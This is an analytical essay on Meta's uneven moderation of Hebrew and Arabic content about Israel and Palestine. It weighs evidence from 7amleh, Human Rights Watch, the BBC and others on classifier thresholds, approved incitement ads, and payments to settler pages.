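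Nashif also concluded more broadly, in The Intercept's paraphrase, that machine learning clearly cannot deter explicit incitement, despite Meta's claim that it can. "Does not" would be safer than "cannot", because 7amleh's own AI tool, the Violence Indicator, uses word lists and context to find harmful Hebrew posts. It flagged 17,403 cases of incitement on Facebook in 2024. The tool presumably makes mistakes too, but if a small non-profit can find Hebrew incitement automatically, Meta should be able to. 7amleh's 2025 report likewise blames Meta's priorities rather than its capacity.

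Meta can catch the most common phrases without a classifier. According to the Guardian, Meta keeps banks of images, phrases and videos it has already judged to break its rules, and its software matches new posts against them. 7amleh's tool found the Hebrew for "Erase Gaza" more than 18,000 times in Facebook comments in 2024, so a phrase bank could have caught many comments, but it would also have caught people quoting the slogan to condemn it.

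All this evidence concerns posts and comments. The case against the Hebrew classifier is fairly strong without the approved ads, which add little to it because the classifier may not screen ads at all.

### Lower thresholds and removed posts

Nashif told The Intercept that the war had brought "a continued pattern of Meta's clear bias and discrimination against Palestinians". The clearest example of different treatment came in October 2023, when Meta set the threshold for Instagram comments at 25% in the Palestinian territories, lower than anywhere else.

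The Wall Street Journal reported Meta's explanation that managers had tightened the automatic filters because hateful comments from the region surged after the Hamas attack. When the comments continued, a Meta manager pointed to the Palestinian territories in particular, and Meta tightened the filters again for those territories alone. One employee objected in an internal forum that "what we're saying and what we're doing seem completely opposed".

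The BBC's *How Facebook restricted news in Palestinian territories* describes leaked messages, including an engineer's warning that the change might be "introducing a new bias into the system against Palestinian users". Meta told the BBC that a "spike in hateful content" from the territories had made the measure necessary. It said it had since reversed its wartime policy changes, but did not say when. PBS's *Meta's Oversight Board reversed initial decisions to remove 2 videos* reported that, as of 11 December 2023, Meta had not restored its thresholds to their earlier levels.

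A surge in hateful comments could justify a temporary change. But Meta was not using its Hebrew classifier on these comments, so it is unclear how Meta knew where the surge was worst. If managers relied on classifier scores, they would have seen more hostile speech in Arabic regardless of what people were writing in Hebrew.

The unused classifier also made the measure lopsided. Meta lowered the threshold for Israel too, to 40%, but a threshold only matters where a classifier produces a score. The classifier built to detect hostile speech in Hebrew did not score Hebrew comments on Instagram, so lowering the threshold can have had little effect on them. The thresholds for Israel and the Palestinian territories differed by 15 percentage points, but the practical difference was probably much larger.

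This is good evidence of unequal treatment, but weaker evidence that it was intentional. Meta told the BBC that any suggestion that it deliberately suppresses a particular voice is "unequivocally false". After the engineer's warning, though, the company could hardly claim that it hadn't foreseen the risk.

The best-known count of suppressed posts comes from Human Rights Watch's *Meta's Broken Promises* (2023). The organisation asked the public, in English, Arabic and Hebrew, for examples of online censorship of any viewpoint on Israel and Palestine. It reviewed 1,285 reports and discarded those it could not substantiate or that might be incitement. Of the remaining 1,050 cases, 1,049 involved peaceful support for Palestinians and one support for Israel.

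The ratio is striking, but it isn't a measure of bias, because supporters of Israel may be less likely to follow Human Rights Watch or send it complaints. The organisation warns that its cases do not necessarily reflect the overall distribution of censorship. The count does show that Meta suppressed a large amount of legitimate speech. Most of the posts were in English, so Meta's Arabic classifier cannot explain most of the cases.

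The BBC used engagement data instead of complaints. It compared comments, reactions and shares on the Facebook pages of 20 Palestinian news organisations in the year before and the year after the Hamas attack. Engagement fell by 77%, while it rose by nearly 37% on 20 Israeli pages and by almost 100% on 30 Arabic-language pages based elsewhere. The rise on the other Arabic-language pages makes a general penalty on Arabic unlikely. But engagement can fall for reasons other than moderation, including internet blackouts in Gaza. Meta said that pages posting only about the war were more likely to be affected.

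Some of the imbalance may come from government takedown requests rather than software. Columbia Journalism Review cites an Israeli state attorney's report that a government cyber unit sent Google and Facebook more than 14,000 such requests in 2018, and that the companies granted about 90% of them. Evelyn Douek, a law professor at Stanford, said in The Intercept's *Israel Asked Facebook to Censor Iran War Content, Internal Documents Show* (2026) that Meta had long complied with many such requests.

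### Why did the Arabic ads pass?

Meta approved 7amleh's Arabic ads in November 2023, while the lowered thresholds were still in force. It should have stopped them if it were simply strict with Arabic and lax with Hebrew.

The puzzle arises partly because The Intercept described the threshold change as applying to Arabic posts. The Journal and Shtaya say it applied to comments from particular places. The Oversight Board describes a wider change that covered content from Israel and Gaza in all languages, under several of Meta's rules, including those on hate speech and incitement. Nashif works in Haifa, Israel, so Meta's systems may not have treated 7amleh's ads as Palestinian content. But these ads were so blatant that the threshold should hardly have mattered.

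A better explanation is that much of Meta's strictness towards Palestinians concerns a different rule, the policy on Dangerous Organisations and Individuals, which forbids praise and support for groups such as Hamas. Human Rights Watch lists this policy first among the causes of wrongful removals. Cristiano (2026), in *The Platformicide of Palestine 2021–2025*, a study published by 7amleh, analysed 3,520 cases that users had submitted to the group. Of the 1,144 cases in which the rule Meta had applied could be identified, 57% involved this policy. Cristiano acknowledges that the sample is not random, because people submitted cases they thought were wrong.

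Software built to detect support for an armed group could remove many innocent Arabic posts and still approve an Arabic text that calls for killing Palestinians but names no group. In 2023, 7amleh could have tested this with an Arabic ad mourning a relative as a "shaheed", or martyr, a word Meta often treated as a sign of support for terrorism. A rejection would have suggested that Meta applied its Arabic screening to ads but that the screening targeted the wrong content. The same ad would be less informative now because Meta changed how it treats the word in July 2024.

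The other likely explanation is that ad review did not use either hostile speech classifier. Both explanations could be true, but neither rules out bias by Meta, because Palestinians could still lose legitimate posts under one rule while getting little protection from another.

### Ads that ran

7amleh wrote that Meta "reaps financial benefits" from harmful content, though the same statement calls the gains "inadvertent". Among the ads that ran, and so could earn Meta money, the Larudee ad is the clearest call to violence.

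"Migrate Now" was less explicit. Its Arabic ads urged "Arabs in Judea and Samaria", an Israeli name for the West Bank, to move to Jordan "before it's too late". 7amleh called the message coded intimidation, which is a fair reading in the second month of a war. But the wording contains no call to violence, and software designed to detect one could easily approve the ads.

In 2025 Al Jazeera identified more than 100 Facebook ads that promoted settlement housing or sought donations for Israeli military units in Gaza, according to Arab News' *Google, Meta ran over 100,000 ads for firms on UN settlement blacklist* (2026). Some came from Regavim, a settler organisation, and called for the demolition of Palestinian homes, schools and a children's water park. Meta said it had removed some ads under its policies on social issues, elections and politics, but would not confirm whether it prohibits ads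 for settlements. Arab News found no explicit rule against such ads at either Meta or Google. Many of the ads may therefore have complied with Meta's rules, unlike 7amleh's test ads.

The figure in the headline comes from The New Humanitarian, which searched both companies' ad libraries in 2026 for ads from firms on a UN list of businesses involved in settlements. It found more than 100,000, from 39 firms. Most came from Booking.com, Airbnb and Tripadvisor, so the total has little to do with incitement. At least seven firms advertised products or services directly tied to settlements.

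The military fundraising ads are better evidence of failed enforcement. 7amleh reports that Ekō and The Guardian found at least 117 of them in July 2025, seeking money for equipment such as sniper tripods and drones for Israeli units in Gaza. The ads appeared to break Meta's rules on promoting lethal equipment, and Meta removed them only after journalists and campaigners intervened. Meta had removed 98 similar ads after an Ekō investigation in 2024, but identical campaigns reappeared. This record casts some doubt on Meta's argument, made in response to the 2023 test, that it can review ads again after they go live.

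The money involved was probably small. The 117 ads received at least 76,000 views in the UK and the EU. At an assumed price of $10 per thousand views, that would be $760, while Meta's revenue in 2023 was $134.9 billion. Meta does earn money from harmful ads, but these sums are too small to be a plausible reason for accepting them. Saving money on ad review would be a more plausible motive, though none of these cases measures the savings.

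### Payments to pages

7amleh has since examined Meta's payments to users. Meta places ads on some users' videos and posts and shares the revenue with them. In *Monetizing Occupation*, a 7amleh report published in April, Qadi (2026) looked for Israeli far-right and settler pages among those that Meta pays. Qadi took an initial list from an archive based on Meta's records of paid publishers, then reviewed the pages by hand.

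One page promotes the Hilltop Youth, a settler group that Qadi describes as building illegal outposts and attacking Palestinian property. The page joined the programme in late 2024. Another belongs to Tom Nisani, an activist who posted "Occupation, deportation, settlement" in December 2023. Meta requires paid pages to follow its Community Standards and, according to Qadi, vets them more closely than ordinary pages.

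The evidence that Meta paid these pages is stronger than the evidence that it paid for incitement. Qadi's examples of Nisani's paid posts date from August and September 2025, long after the deportation post. A third page, run by a settler who sells tours, earned money from a post about a beauty spot near a settlement. Paying a page whose other posts break the rules still violates Meta's standards, but it is different from approving a violent ad.

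Nashif argues that the payments encourage more such posts. He told Middle East Eye that this was "a vicious cycle" (*Meta 'financially enabling' Israeli settler violence against Palestinians, report says*). Meta did not respond to the outlet before publication. Palestinians in the West Bank and Gaza cannot join the programme because Meta does not list Palestine as an eligible country. This is the most straightforward inequality in Qadi's report because it does not depend on how anyone interprets a post.

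### Responsibility for violence

Nashif was more cautious about Meta's role in violence. He told The Intercept that Meta "may hold at least partial responsibility" for some of the harm Palestinians were suffering because it had failed to act. Nobody saw the test ads, so they did not contribute to that harm.

Supporting the claim would require evidence that connects particular attacks with content on Meta's platforms. It would have to show that the attackers saw the content or used it to organise, that the content affected what they did, and that Meta had a realistic chance to remove it. A lawsuit in Kenya, which 7amleh cites as a precedent, shows what such evidence can look like. It concerns an Ethiopian professor whose address was circulated on Facebook with threats against him before his murder.

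7amleh's most direct evidence of a link to violence in the West Bank comes from WhatsApp, which Meta also owns, rather than from ads. The Israeli monitoring group FakeReporter identified dozens of WhatsApp groups that settlers had created to organise attacks and track Palestinian targets. But WhatsApp messages are encrypted, so a better Hebrew classifier or stricter ad review would not have stopped them. 7amleh says people repeatedly reported the activity to Meta and to the Israeli authorities without effect. If so, Meta's fault lies mainly in how it handled those warnings, not in its automated screening.

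Under the UN's guiding principles on business and human rights, companies should look for risks and prevent harm. A company can fall short of this standard even if no one has proved that a post led to an attack. In April 2024 a UN working group and seven UN special rapporteurs wrote to Zuckerberg that Meta's inaction risked "contributing to atrocity crimes". The ad tests are relevant to this standard because Meta learned in 2023 that its review approved ads calling for mass killing, and it approved more of them in 2025.

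### What 7amleh wants Meta to do

In 2023 7amleh asked Meta to fix its classifiers and its wider moderation procedures. It also pointed to *Palestinian digital rights coalition calls on Meta to stop dehumanizing Palestinians*, in which a coalition of Palestinian groups demanded, among other things, an end to "AI bias". 7amleh made more specific demands in its 2025 report. It wanted Meta to build better Hebrew classifiers, bring Hebrew fully into its policy precision scoring, employ trained Hebrew moderation teams, and find incitement itself instead of waiting for civil society to report it. The demand about scoring follows directly from The Guardian's findings, and it would be easy to verify whether Meta had met it if Meta published the scores.

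By June 2026 the emphasis had moved to over-enforcement. According to Mondoweiss' *New report details Meta's crackdown on Palestinian digital content* (2026), 7amleh wanted a human rights audit of how Meta moderates content about Palestine, a reformed policy on dangerous organisations, better Arabic moderation and stronger protection for journalism. Nashif said that Palestinians increasingly relied on digital platforms to document violations and preserve collective memory.

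He had returned to the subject of automated moderation two months earlier, in The New Arab's *Meta accused of monetising Israeli extremist platforms while denying Palestinians digital rights* (2026). He said that Meta had moderated Arabic for more than a decade but had begun to moderate Hebrew systematically only in September 2023, and that Israelis had grown used to violent language in their feeds. The date matches Meta's announcement that the Hebrew classifier was complete. The BSR audit found wrongful removals in both Arabic and Hebrew in 2021, so Meta was already moderating some Hebrew by then, even if not systematically.

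Nashif also called on Meta to treat all creators and media by "one standard". For payments, that would mainly mean changing who is eligible. A single standard is harder to achieve in automated moderation, because using the same threshold for every language does not treat users equally when some classifiers are less accurate than others. If the Arabic classifiers handle the Palestinian dialect worse, as BSR suspected, even a uniform 80% threshold could wrongly remove more Palestinian posts.

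7amleh argues that paid content should meet a higher standard than ordinary posts because Meta actively promotes it. But neither 7amleh's 2023 statement nor its 2025 recommendations ask Meta to disclose which classifiers screen ads. Meta could disclose this without revealing how the classifiers work, and the disclosure would show whether Meta needs to repair its Hebrew classifier or start using it on ads.
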